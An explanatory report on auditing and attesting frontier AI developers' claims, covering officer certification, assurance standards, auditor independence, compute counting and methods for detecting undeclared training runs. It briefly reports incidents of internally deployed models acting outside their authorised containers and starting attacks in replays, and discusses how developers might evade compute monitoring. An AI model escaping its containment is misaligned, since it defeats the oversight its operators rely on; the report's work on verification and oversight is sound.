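| 30 July | "We searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. We are still investigating the cause." | "There were three incidents, and the models believed they were in a simulation." |
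| 9 September | "An automated search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents and no others as severe." | "There were only four incidents." |
| 9 October | "These are the less severe cases that we have identified to date." | "This list is complete." |
| 23 October | "In our replays, newer models started this attack less often." | "The newer models are safer." |

Anthropic's wording was often close to what the evidence supported. In July it gave the size of its search and promised to update the post, so its count accurately described what it had found. Its explanation was the larger mistake, because it could have said the cause was unknown. Waiting until September would have avoided both errors, but the public would have learned of three break-ins about six weeks later than it did. Certifying a narrow claim promptly seems better than waiting to certify a complete one, as long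 as somebody has a duty to correct the certificate.

A company can also use narrow wording to avoid a question. In a letter of 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not addressed its question about how many times in the past year the company's internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. Nobody at Anthropic could have certified a total then, but an officer could have said so and described the search under way.

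### How an inquiry fails

The most common failure is probably that people sign sub-certifications without checking the claims. This is easy to recognise because the sub-certifications have identical wording, arrive within minutes of the request and never list an exception. If a company changes its models every week, six statements without exceptions should make an officer suspicious. She can test the process by sending out a draft claim that contains an obvious mistake. If all six people sign it, their earlier signatures are weak evidence that they checked those claims.

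The map of facts and people can also have a gap that no signature would reveal. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not consider the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, where the filters against biological weapons questions were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also concluded, rightly, that other such problems it did not yet know about were now more likely. Qualcomm's lawyers failed to draw that conclusion from their own late discovery.

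When staff report no problems, an officer can't easily tell whether there are none or whether staff are afraid to speak up. The best sign of fear is that the company keeps learning of problems from outsiders first. In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a second failure on its contractor platforms from an outside tip. This doesn't show that anyone inside had kept quiet, since perhaps nobody there knew. But after such a tip, an officer should ask who knew and whether they had tried to tell anyone.

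Some officers sign first and collect the evidence afterwards, when a regulator or journalist asks for it. This is usually clear from the dates, as when a sample drawn in April is used to support a certificate signed in March. Late evidence can show that the claim was true, but not that the officer had grounds for it when she signed. Tarnbrook's auditor could detect this by comparing the file with the fingerprint received on the day of signing.

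### What whistleblower protection adds

Every sub-certification reaches the officer through the people whose work it describes. Whistleblower protection gives the officer another way to learn about problems. If a manager at Tarnbrook told the engineer who doubted a fingerprint to stop asking about it, that doubt would never appear in a sub-certification, but it might appear in an anonymous report.

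California's SB 53 protects some of these reports. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and bars frontier developers from retaliating against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and brief their officers and directors on those reports at least once a quarter. An officer who attended a briefing would find it hard to claim later that she did not know about the concerns it covered. At listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act separately protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders.

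California's whistleblower protection leaves out most engineers and, it seems, contractors, who may be the first to notice that a log is wrong or a filter is off. An employee might also hesitate to report one mislabelled test as a catastrophic danger, although a false published result could itself violate the Act. Whistleblowers cannot report a problem that nobody has noticed, so none at Anthropic or Irregular could have revealed the open internet connection before July 2026.

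Before signing, the officer should ask whoever runs the channel, not the evaluation managers, whether any open report concerns Claims A or B. If the channel has received nothing for two years, internal audit can submit a test report and check whether it reaches the officer.

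## Carrying out the independent attestation

An auditor attesting to Claims A and B must reach its own conclusion about the statements that Tarnbrook's chief technology officer signed. Checking that she inquired carefully is not enough, because six honest sub-certifications can still support a false claim. The auditor needs evidence about Heron's training and tests, and most of it will have to come from Tarnbrook.

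IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets out the international procedure. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has similar standards, whose section numbers begin with AT-C. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed Attestation Changes*, section 105 applies to every engagement, the 200 series covers the different types of engagement, and the 300 series adds rules for particular subjects. No section covers AI models, so an auditor of Heron would have only the general rules.

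Evaluators who are not accountants may use the international standard, ISAE 3000, if their own rules on ethics and quality control are at least as demanding as those for accountants. A non-profit such as METR could therefore issue a report under the standard, but it would need the independence checks and record-keeping of an audit firm.

### Examinations, reviews and agreed-upon procedures

An American examination (AT-C 205) gives reasonable assurance, and a review (AT-C 210) gives limited assurance. Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* explains that in an examination, the practitioner can give an opinion on either the subject itself or the company's assertion about it. In the lightest engagement, agreed-upon procedures (AT-C 215), the practitioner carries out a fixed list of steps and reports the findings without an opinion. PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, an older version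 of the rules, includes the same arrangement. The IAASB does not count this work as assurance.

| Engagement | Typical work on Claim B | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Examination | Test whether the log is reliable and compare it with other records | "In our opinion, Claim B is fairly stated in all material respects." |
| Review | Question staff and look for results that do not fit together | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Claim B is not fairly stated." |
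| Agreed-upon procedures | Recalculate 14 fingerprints and compare them with the released model's | "Thirteen fingerprints matched and one did not." |

Tarnbrook's log is faulty because it copies the expected fingerprint from the release paperwork, and an auditor might notice this in an examination but not in a review. A reviewer mainly asks questions and compares figures, although questions alone are not sufficient, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*. The AICPA's draft of February 2026 would not require a reviewer to obtain evidence that the company's information is accurate and complete. A reviewer could read the log, question the test engineer, find that the answers match the log, and truthfully report that nothing had come to light.

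However, if something suggests a material misstatement, IAASB requires the reviewer to do more work until they can dismiss or confirm the suspicion. The report must also tell readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

Agreed-upon procedures suit a reader with technical staff, such as an insurer whose engineers know which 14 fingerprints matter. They are less suitable for the public, because a developer that helps choose the steps can leave out awkward ones and few readers would notice.

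An evaluator that runs its own tests on Heron could instead perform a direct examination. AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) allows this even if the company has not measured anything itself. Under the international standard, Tarnbrook could not turn such an examination into an attestation by signing the evaluator's numbers afterwards, because the evaluator would still have done the measuring.

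### Accepting the work

Before accepting the engagement, the auditor must have no reason to doubt their own independence, have a competent team, and expect to obtain the evidence they need. The criteria must be suitable and available to the intended readers. Tarnbrook's rewritten Claims A and B could meet these conditions, but the original Claim C could not.

IAASB allows a separate conclusion on each claim, with different levels of assurance if necessary. Tarnbrook could buy reasonable assurance on Claim A and limited assurance on Claim B. That would serve readers poorly, because Tarnbrook's records are weakest on Claim B.

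The engagement letter should give the auditor all relevant records, any further information they ask for, and unrestricted access to the staff they need to question. It should also take effect before the tests begin. An auditor engaged later can't observe steps already completed, such as an engineer loading the weights, and under the standard this may be a scope limitation.

Suppose the auditor finds the test log unreliable, and Tarnbrook proposes changing the examination of Claim B to a review. The auditor should refuse, because a lack of evidence for reasonable assurance is not an acceptable reason to switch to limited assurance. Even after a justified change, the auditor may not disregard what they have already found.

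### Assessing the risks and gathering evidence

The auditor next works out how each claim could be false. In an examination under the AICPA's draft, the auditor might assess existence, completeness and accuracy separately, according to the Journal of Accountancy. For Claim B, the auditor would ask whether all 14 evaluations took place, whether the annex includes every completed run, and whether the results are right. Completeness is the hardest to check because a missing run leaves no trace in the annex.

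For Claim A, the obvious risk is that Tarnbrook wrongly excluded the failed attempt from its count. A developer could lower its total by labeling ordinary training jobs as part of such an attempt. If Heron's training had started from the supposedly discarded weights, the total would be 10.4 × 10^25 operations, which would put the model over the threshold. A good auditor would therefore spend more time on the excluded 1.4 × 10^25 operations than on an equal amount of ordinary pretraining.

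IAASB gives rough rules for judging evidence, with exceptions. Evidence from outside the company is usually more reliable than evidence from inside it, a written record is better than a later recollection, and direct observation is better than inference. By these rules, a fingerprint that the auditor watches a machine calculate is better than one in the log, and the log is better than the engineer's memory. If two sources conflict, the auditor has to find out why before relying on either.

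Few accountants could judge whether Heron's training jobs were part of one run, so the auditor will need specialists. The auditor must check their competence and objectivity, understand their field well enough to assess their work, and take sole responsibility for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on outside experts to match changes in the accountants' ethics code. The amendments apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, which would include one that Tarnbrook starts in January.

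Objective experts may be hard to find in such a small field, where the people who best understand how test environments fail are often the ones who build them. The 2013 standard warns that there may be no sufficient safeguard if an expert played a significant role in preparing the information being examined. Irregular, which built some of Anthropic's cybersecurity test environments, would therefore be a poor choice of expert on whether those environments had been sealed.

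### The representation letter

Near the end of the engagement, the auditor asks senior management for a representation letter. This letter is separate from the assertion, which is the claim the auditor examines. It covers what management has told the auditor, and the IAASB requires it to confirm that management has provided all the relevant information it knows of. In the United States, practitioners must request written representations in every attestation engagement, including agreed-upon procedures, according to Weaver's *AICPA Issues Clarified Attestation Standard*.

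Tarnbrook's letter might read:

> We have given you all the information we know of that is relevant to Claims A and B, including every record of a training job or test run that could contradict them. Both claims follow the definitions in their annexes and omit nothing relevant. We have told you of every weakness we know of in the systems that keep these records, except clearly trivial ones. Heron's training used no weights from the earlier attempt.

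The last sentence addresses the auditor's main worry about Claim A but does not resolve it. Under the international standard, a representation is necessary but never sufficient evidence, and a reliable letter doesn't reduce the other work the auditor must do. The letter does make it harder for an executive to say later that nobody asked about the discarded weights.

The auditor must also consider whether the signers could be expected to know what they are confirming. A chief executive who has never seen the training records adds little by signing a statement about them. If management refuses to sign, or the auditor doubts its honesty, the auditor has to reconsider everything else management has said.

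The letter should be dated as close as practicable to the auditor's report, and not after it. If the officer signs her certificate on 1 March and the auditor reports on 22 March, her certificate can't replace the letter, because someone at Tarnbrook has to confirm that nothing relevant emerged in those three weeks.

### Controls and claims

An auditor can also attest to the systems that produce a claim. AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016) lists internal control and behaviour, such as compliance with laws, among the possible subjects. Under PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, an archived standard, management must first accept responsibility for the controls and evaluate them against suitable criteria.

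For Tarnbrook, an opinion on controls might cover whether the logging system reliably recorded every test between 1 January and 1 March. An opinion on Claim B would cover whether the 14 reported evaluations used the released weights. Either opinion can be favourable while the other is not. The controls might work throughout that period except on the day of the biological weapons test, or an engineer might load the right weights every time even though no control would have stopped her from loading the wrong ones.

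In a reasonable assurance engagement, IAASB requires the auditor to test the controls if other procedures cannot provide enough evidence. Tarnbrook's claim to have reported every completed run calls for this testing, because the auditor has to find out whether staff could have deleted one.

Opinions on controls are attractive for products that change every week, because nobody can audit each new version in time. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a technology company's controls, with certification of AI agents and quarterly tests. But an opinion on controls covers only a past period, so if a developer replaced its logging system the next day, readers would need a new report.

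### Four possible conclusions

An unmodified conclusion means that the auditor found the claim free from material misstatement, at the chosen level of assurance. The other three depend on whether the auditor found an error or lacked evidence, and on how far the problem extends:

| Problem | Material but limited in extent | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contains an error | Qualified: fairly stated "except for" the error | Adverse: not fairly stated |
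| The auditor lacks evidence | Qualified: fairly stated "except for" the possible effects of the gap | Disclaimer: no conclusion |

The IAASB treats a problem as pervasive if it isn't confined to specific parts of the claim, affects or could affect a substantial proportion of the claim, or concerns a disclosure that is fundamental to the reader's understanding. If Tarnbrook ran all 14 evaluations on an old copy of Heron, the conclusion on Claim B should be adverse. If it ran only the biological weapons test on the old copy, a qualified conclusion seems defensible because readers would know exactly which result not to trust. But an auditor could also reasonably call that error pervasive, since many readers read the annex mainly for the biological weapons result.

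A disclaimer must not hide a known error. If the auditor knows that one test used the wrong copy and has no evidence on the other 13, the report has to describe both problems.

An auditor who lacks evidence can also withdraw. The current American standard for reviews does not provide for a qualified conclusion or a disclaimer when evidence is missing. A 2025 proposal reported by the Journal of Accountancy would have allowed both from December 2026, but the AICPA withdrew it and moved the change into its larger 2026 draft. Under that draft, withdrawal would still be preferable to a disclaimer if the gap in evidence could be pervasive. The draft would take effect only in June 2029, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards*. Withdrawal protects the auditor's reputation, but a disclaimer is more useful to the public because it explains what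 the auditor could not see.

An auditor can add an "emphasis of matter" paragraph to an unmodified report to direct readers to an important fact that the developer has disclosed. For example, the paragraph could point to the disclosure in Claim A that Heron was trained partly using Osprey, the larger model. If Claim A omits Osprey, adding such a paragraph doesn't correct the claim, because a material omission is itself a misstatement.

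The auditor must also read everything else in the document that contains its report. If Tarnbrook printed the report in a launch brochure announcing that "independent experts found Heron safe", the auditor would have to object and could withhold the report if Tarnbrook kept the sentence. A badge can appear on the website only if there is a written report that readers can easily find.

### Records without the model

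Suppose Tarnbrook lets the auditor see its logs, storage records and saved test answers, and question its staff, but does not let anyone outside the company query Heron. The auditor may still be able to give an opinion, depending on the claim. The IAASB does not consider a forbidden procedure a scope limitation if the auditor can obtain enough evidence another way.

The restriction hardly matters for Claim A, because Heron's answers would reveal almost nothing about how many operations its training took. Good records could still support an unmodified conclusion.

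The auditor's conclusion on Claim B depends on what other records exist. The storage system may show which file each test machine opened, and an employee can recalculate that file's fingerprint while the auditor watches. If this works for all 14 evaluations and the log of completed runs is reliable, the auditor can again give an unmodified conclusion. If the storage record for one evaluation is missing, a qualified conclusion may be enough.

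If all the storage records are missing, only the faulty log connects the results to the released weights. The auditor could have repeated some evaluations on Heron to see whether the results were similar, but Tarnbrook has forbidden that. In that case, the auditor should disclaim a conclusion on Claim B or withdraw. They should not write that "nothing came to our attention" in the records provided, because those records did not include the ones they needed.

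The wording of a claim about behaviour can also determine whether an auditor can check it. An auditor could check "Heron refused 98 per cent of 2,000 dangerous requests in February" against the saved answers. "Heron refuses dangerous requests" is a claim about how the model behaves now, including on questions that Tarnbrook may never have tried. Without access to the model, an auditor has no adequate way to test that claim and should disclaim a conclusion.

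An auditor should disclaim an opinion when missing evidence could hide a material error across much of the claim and no other evidence can replace it. But an auditor who foresees a disclaimer must decline voluntary work, so a developer that denies the auditor access to its model may leave no public sign of having done so. Under a mandatory audit, such as the one required in Illinois from 2028, the auditor could accept the work and publish the disclaimer.

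### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) around how much access the auditor has. Each higher level gives the auditor more access and requires less trust in the company. The table gives their forecasts and rough cost estimates from January 2026. They describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Expected feasibility | Rough cost |
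|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, written representations, a few weeks or months | The company's statements are largely true | Already feasible | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, compute records, interviews across the company, at least several months | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
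| AAL-3 | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything, several years | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with investment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | No unknown way of evading the checks exists | Possibly late 2027, with investment | Several million dollars a year |

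An AAL-1 audit should catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. At AAL-2, an auditor could repeat a sample of internal evaluations and detect whether the company published only its best results. Audits at both levels might miss a hidden training run. The auditor should detect a large one at AAL-3, if the company can account for its computing, and even a relatively small one at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

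Only AAL-1 is clearly established. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. METR's early 2026 exercise with four developers resembled AAL-2 in its use of private information, but the companies' right to withdraw makes it weak evidence that AAL-2 is routine. The two higher levels rely partly on technology still under development.

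Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 "limited assurance", but it does not always meet the accountants' definition. At AAL-1, an auditor's only evidence of how Heron was trained might be Tarnbrook's written statements. Such statements cannot support a conclusion on their own at either of the accountants' levels of assurance, so the auditor could not give even limited assurance on Claim A. The auditor could give limited assurance on a narrower claim that they tested directly, such as whether Heron helped with a given set of cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would not call AAL-1 work an audit.

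AAL-2 could probably support reasonable assurance on both Claims A and B, if the samples were large enough and the auditor found no sign of deceit. A claim that Tarnbrook had trained no other large model would need something closer to AAL-3. AAL-4 is meant for readers, such as rival governments, who expect a rich and determined company to cheat. It goes beyond ordinary reasonable assurance, for which the IAASB expects evidence to be persuasive rather than conclusive.

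Reasonable or limited assurance indicates how confident the auditor is about a particular claim, while an AAL indicates how much of the company the auditor could see and how much dishonesty the method could withstand. A report on Heron should give both. An insurer who read "Reasonable assurance on Claim B, at AAL-2" would know that the auditor was fairly confident in the claim, assuming no deliberate deception by Tarnbrook.

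### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who hopes the developer will hire them again has a motive to avoid offending it, even if they meet the formal independence rules.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that under most current proposals for licensed private verifiers, including the FRONTIER Act, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. The essay proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk would lose money by underestimating it. Connecticut has already enacted a pilot in which the state may approve up to five verifiers. Their certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

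Advocates of private oversight argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do, and that competition would keep the verifiers' standards up to date. Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the state licenses and holds to safety standards. Dean Ball compares his version to bank supervision, and the non-profit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

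Competition among verifiers only helps if it rewards rigorous audits. If developers are the customers, a verifier can win business by being quick, cheap and lenient. A regulator could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it would have to detect the leniency first, which is hard because a weak audit of a model that happens to cause no harm looks much like a good one. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after an experiment changed how they were assigned and paid.

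Insurance would give the assessor a better motive and could supplement an attestation, but it could not replace one. An insurer's loss is capped by the policy limit and its own capital, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that costs $10 billion from one that costs $1 trillion. An insurer also does not need to know whether Claim A is true if a small error in the operation count would not change the expected payout.

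The White House accord is even less specific. Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out that it calls for independent assessments without defining independence, setting qualifications or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would presumably benefit from stricter entry requirements. But the gap she describes is real, and her example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then approves them would worry auditors.

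Desai also imagines a developer that disputes a serious finding and presses the evaluator to narrow the scope. The rules on changing an engagement already cover this, since an auditor needs a reasonable justification for narrowing the scope and must keep the finding. But these rules help only if the auditor has agreed to follow a standard that contains them, which the accord does not require.

Brundage and colleagues would tighten the independence rules as the levels rise. AAL-1 would require ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 would add waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, published terms, and limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. This makes sense because deeper audits cost more and last longer, so an auditor paid by the developer would depend on it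 more. An evaluator with a yearly budget of $5 million that accepted a $3 million contract would get 60 per cent of its income from the company it was judging.

For the largest developers, finding qualified people is probably harder than finding the money, since $1 million is tiny beside what they spend on training. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither skill is enough for every part of the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest teams from several organisations, an accreditation programme, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the US audit regulator. Accreditation could keep out incompetent firms, but it might also keep out the small research groups that know most about models.

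Most evaluators also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most could only query a model from outside, under confidential contracts, and that some received funding from the developers. An evaluator with other funding can still lose access to the next model after a harsh report. Paying evaluators from a public fund would not solve this unless they also had a right of access.

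### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators, which Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026, would solve part of the access problem. An evaluator working beside the risk team can watch tests as they happen instead of reconstructing them later from a log that may be unreliable. This access would resemble AAL-3 in some respects if the evaluators could examine whatever they thought relevant.

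Evaluators who also advise a developer might be much less independent. An evaluator who suggests a fix in April and assesses it in May is judging their own advice, even if the developer pays them nothing. Someone also has to decide whether a paragraph that the company wants to redact is sensitive or merely embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues accept redacted public reports, with full versions for the board, the executives and in some cases regulators. A regulator with the full version could check whether the company had misused its right to redact.

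An attestation must conclude whether Claim B was fairly stated, and embedded evaluators might publish useful observations all year without doing so. It may be better for them to collect evidence as events occur and for a separate auditor to sign the opinion. The IAASB allows an auditor to use another practitioner's work after judging whether it is adequate. The auditor would then have evidence from people who saw the February tests, but would still need to assess whether they had become too close to the staff they were observing to be objective.

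## Checking claims about compute and training runs

An auditor can calculate the figure in Claim A, 9.0 × 10^25 operations, from the chips Tarnbrook used and how long they ran, or from Heron's size and the amount of text it was trained on. The two calculations use different records, so comparing them can expose an error in either. Neither would reveal training that Tarnbrook left out of both sets of records.

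### Counting operations in two ways

Tarnbrook did most of Heron's pretraining on its own cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which ran for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform at most 989 × 10^12 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the count also depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the job achieved. At 40 per cent:

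20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

The other calculation starts from the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Two of these go into predicting the next token and four into working out how to adjust the weights. Heron has 500 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for any one token, and this stage covered 20.5 trillion tokens:

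6 × 500 × 10^9 × 20.5 × 10^12 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

Tarnbrook used 10,000 rented chips to finish pretraining, processing another 3.2 trillion tokens in 28 days. That adds just under 1.0 × 10^25 operations by either method and brings the pretraining total to 7.1 × 10^25.

Reinforcement learning compute needs a different formula because the model first generates answers and then learns from some of them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning takes about six. Heron generated 10 trillion tokens (1.0 × 10^25 operations) and learned from 3 trillion, including those used in ordinary fine-tuning (0.9 × 10^25 operations). A developer that counted only the learning would report about half of the 1.9 × 10^25 operations in this stage.

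The accuracy of the hardware calculation depends on the utilisation figure. At 30 per cent utilisation, the 90-day stage would have taken 4.6 × 10^25 operations, and at 50 per cent, 7.7 × 10^25. A guess in that range is too imprecise to support a claim that allows an error of 5 per cent. Developers also often calculate utilisation by dividing the model-based count by the chips' peak capacity. If Tarnbrook got its 40 per cent that way, the two calculations would agree automatically, so their agreement would not be evidence for the claim. The auditor needs a separate measurement of utilisation, such as the chips' own performance counters or a timed repeat of a few hundred training steps.

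The count also depends on which operations it includes. Chips often repeat calculations to avoid storing the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), therefore distinguishes the operations a model requires from those the hardware performs. Repetition can add up to a third to the pretraining count, which would take Heron's total to 11.4 × 10^25. Claim A should specify that it excludes repeated calculations.

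Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 for outsiders to estimate its training compute in two ways. The model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours and, for one main configuration, 41 per cent utilisation, which give 4.5 × 10^25. The second estimate is 18 per cent higher, perhaps because it includes crashes, restarts and work after pretraining. An auditor would ask for the records of each job to find out.

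A developer whose only training was the 90-day stage would need another 57 days on the same cluster to cross 10^26 operations. Heron is much closer to the threshold, so 15 unreported days would put it over. If Tarnbrook deleted those days from the cluster's log and the matching tokens from the data log, the two calculations would still agree.

### What the laws count

California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It sets no formula or margin of error and does not address repeated calculations. An operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although it uses far fewer computing resources.

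The EU's AI Act has a broader definition, whose recitals count all compute intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including synthetic data generation. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers may use either the hardware or the model calculation, and should give an estimate they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. An error of that size would not bring Heron below the European threshold of 10^25, because its reported count is about nine times that figure. In the United States, a true count 30 per cent above the reported one would be 11.7 × 10^25, which is over the threshold there.

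The compute used to generate synthetic data could also decide the matter. Suppose that Osprey, the larger model that generated much of Heron's training text, has a trillion active parameters and produced 10 trillion tokens for Heron. Generating them took 2.0 × 10^25 operations. Including those operations would bring Heron's total to 11.0 × 10^25, but it is unclear whether California's term "original training run" covers them. Tarnbrook should report each component separately, so that readers can add up the ones their law requires.

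### Evidence for each number

| Input | Main evidence | Check from outside Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Purchase records, serial numbers, a physical count | Chip seller's delivery records |
| Peak speed | Specification for the chip and number format | Manufacturer, or a short speed test |
| Time | Scheduler logs, cloud invoices, power records | Cloud provider and electricity supplier |
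| Utilisation | Performance counters, timed training steps | Auditor's repeat of some steps |
| Parameters | Weights file and model code | Auditor's own count |
| Tokens | Data-loading logs, saved copies of the weights | Partial re-running of the training |

The best outside evidence is the cloud provider's invoice for the rented chips. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, so 10,000 chips for 28 days should appear as 6.72 million chip-hours. The provider has no reason to bill for less than Tarnbrook used. The auditor should get the invoice directly from the provider, since Tarnbrook could have edited its own copy.

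Electricity records give a rougher check. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the 20,000-chip cluster would use about 60 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. Fifteen omitted days would add another 10 gigawatt-hours. A bill could show that the chips were busy on those days, but not whether they were training Heron or answering customers' questions. An auditor also can't convert power into operations precisely because, as Baker and colleagues explain, the relationship depends on the type of arithmetic, how often the chips fetch data from memory, their clock speed and the temperature.

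Outsiders can confirm how many chips Tarnbrook had and roughly how long they ran. But most records of what the chips were doing are in Tarnbrook's own logs, written by software that its engineers control.

### Looking for computing that nobody declared

An auditor who starts from the training log can test only the runs in it. To find missing runs, the auditor has to start from records that the training team did not write, such as Tarnbrook's payments to cloud companies and chip sellers, its leases and its electricity contracts. Every payment should lead to a cluster that Tarnbrook has declared. This search would miss chips that an investor lent for free or that a partner rented in its own name.

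*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes closing this gap with a directory that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its current owner. Tarnbrook's auditor has no such directory. Building one is conceivable because chip production is concentrated. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips miniaturised enough for efficient training. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by then, and governments might be unable to locate many of them.

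Training Osprey took 3 × 10^26 operations. The 20,000-chip cluster that trained Heron would have needed 439 days to perform them at 40 per cent utilisation, so Tarnbrook probably trained Osprey elsewhere. An auditor could therefore account for all the compute used on that cluster without finding Osprey's training run.

Later fine-tuning can also make a correct compute count obsolete. Claim A is true on 1 March, but another 15 days of training on the cluster would take the model over the threshold, since SB 53 would count that compute too. This would happen without the officer having signed anything false. Tarnbrook should keep a running total of compute and publish a new claim with each substantial update.

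### Re-running parts of the training

A model's weights result from its starting point, its training data and its settings. Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during large training runs. An auditor can start from one checkpoint, repeat the next stretch of training, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Small hardware variations prevent an exact match, so the auditor must set a tolerance. This technique comes from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way for developers to prove that they had trained a model themselves. Other researchers later found ways to defeat the original version.

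Shavit builds a monitoring system around the technique:

1. At random moments, built-in software on each chip briefly stops the work and saves the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. It stores a cryptographic fingerprint of this snapshot where the developer cannot alter it.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, settings and checkpoints.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the stored fingerprints.
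4. For each fingerprint, the developer must supply a transcript that leads to the matching weights. The inspector tests the transcript by re-running parts of it.

The inspector needs surprisingly few chips. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from an illegal run, the number of chips needed for a probability p of catching the run is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so a chip has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a month. A run of 10^26 operations lasting a year would need about 16 per cent of Tarnbrook's chips at full speed, so q is about 0.15. An inspector would have to examine about 15 chips a year for a 90 per cent chance of detection. However, snapshots saved before a run crosses the threshold are not incriminating, so this figure applies only to runs of at least 2 × 10^26 operations.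 For the same chance of detecting runs half that size, the inspector would have to examine about 30 chips.

The system assumes that developers cannot disable the snapshots without leaving physical traces. Every relevant chip would also have to take part, except those exempted because they do other work, such as climate modelling. A developer could try to forge a transcript, or report one long run as several short ones that each began where the last had stopped. Shavit would prevent this splitting by requiring developers to generate the starting weights from a recorded random seed.

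Tarnbrook's auditor can check, without any special chips, that Heron's training did not begin with weights from the failed attempt. If Tarnbrook recorded the random seed, the auditor can regenerate the starting weights, repeat the first stretch of training and compare the result with the first checkpoint. A match is much better evidence than the representation letter.

The checkpoints also help with checking completeness, because they should form an unbroken chain from the random initial weights to the released ones. Suppose Tarnbrook saved a checkpoint every hour during the 90-day stage and hid extra training in a tenth of the 2,160 intervals. Re-running 22 random intervals would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one with hidden training. The re-runs would take 22 hours on the full cluster, but storing the checkpoints could take thousands of terabytes.

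Heron's chain does not cover a separate model such as Osprey, which has its own checkpoints.

### Proving what data a model learned from

Re-running training takes a lot of compute, so the auditor needs a less demanding way to decide which intervals to repeat. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes one. A language model tends to do slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and the method relies on this effect, which peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text and then fades.

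The developer first computes a fingerprint of the whole dataset and derives the random seed from it. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one character in the dataset would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily invent a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. After training, the auditor samples about 1 per cent of the data from each interval between checkpoints and tests whether the checkpoints have memorised it to the expected degree. The auditor also measures how far the weights moved in each interval and repeats the training for any interval that looks suspicious.

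Without the re-running, these tests use about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. For Heron's pretraining, that is less than a day and a half on Tarnbrook's cluster.

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and simulated several kinds of cheating. When they joined the records of two separate runs, the weights jumped at the join and the model showed no memorization of the earlier data. When they filled the gap with artificial checkpoints, those checkpoints failed the memorization test. That test could not detect secretly added data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test. But adding data to one training interval made the weights move unusually far, and re-running that interval revealed the difference. The method could still miss modest additions to a few intervals.

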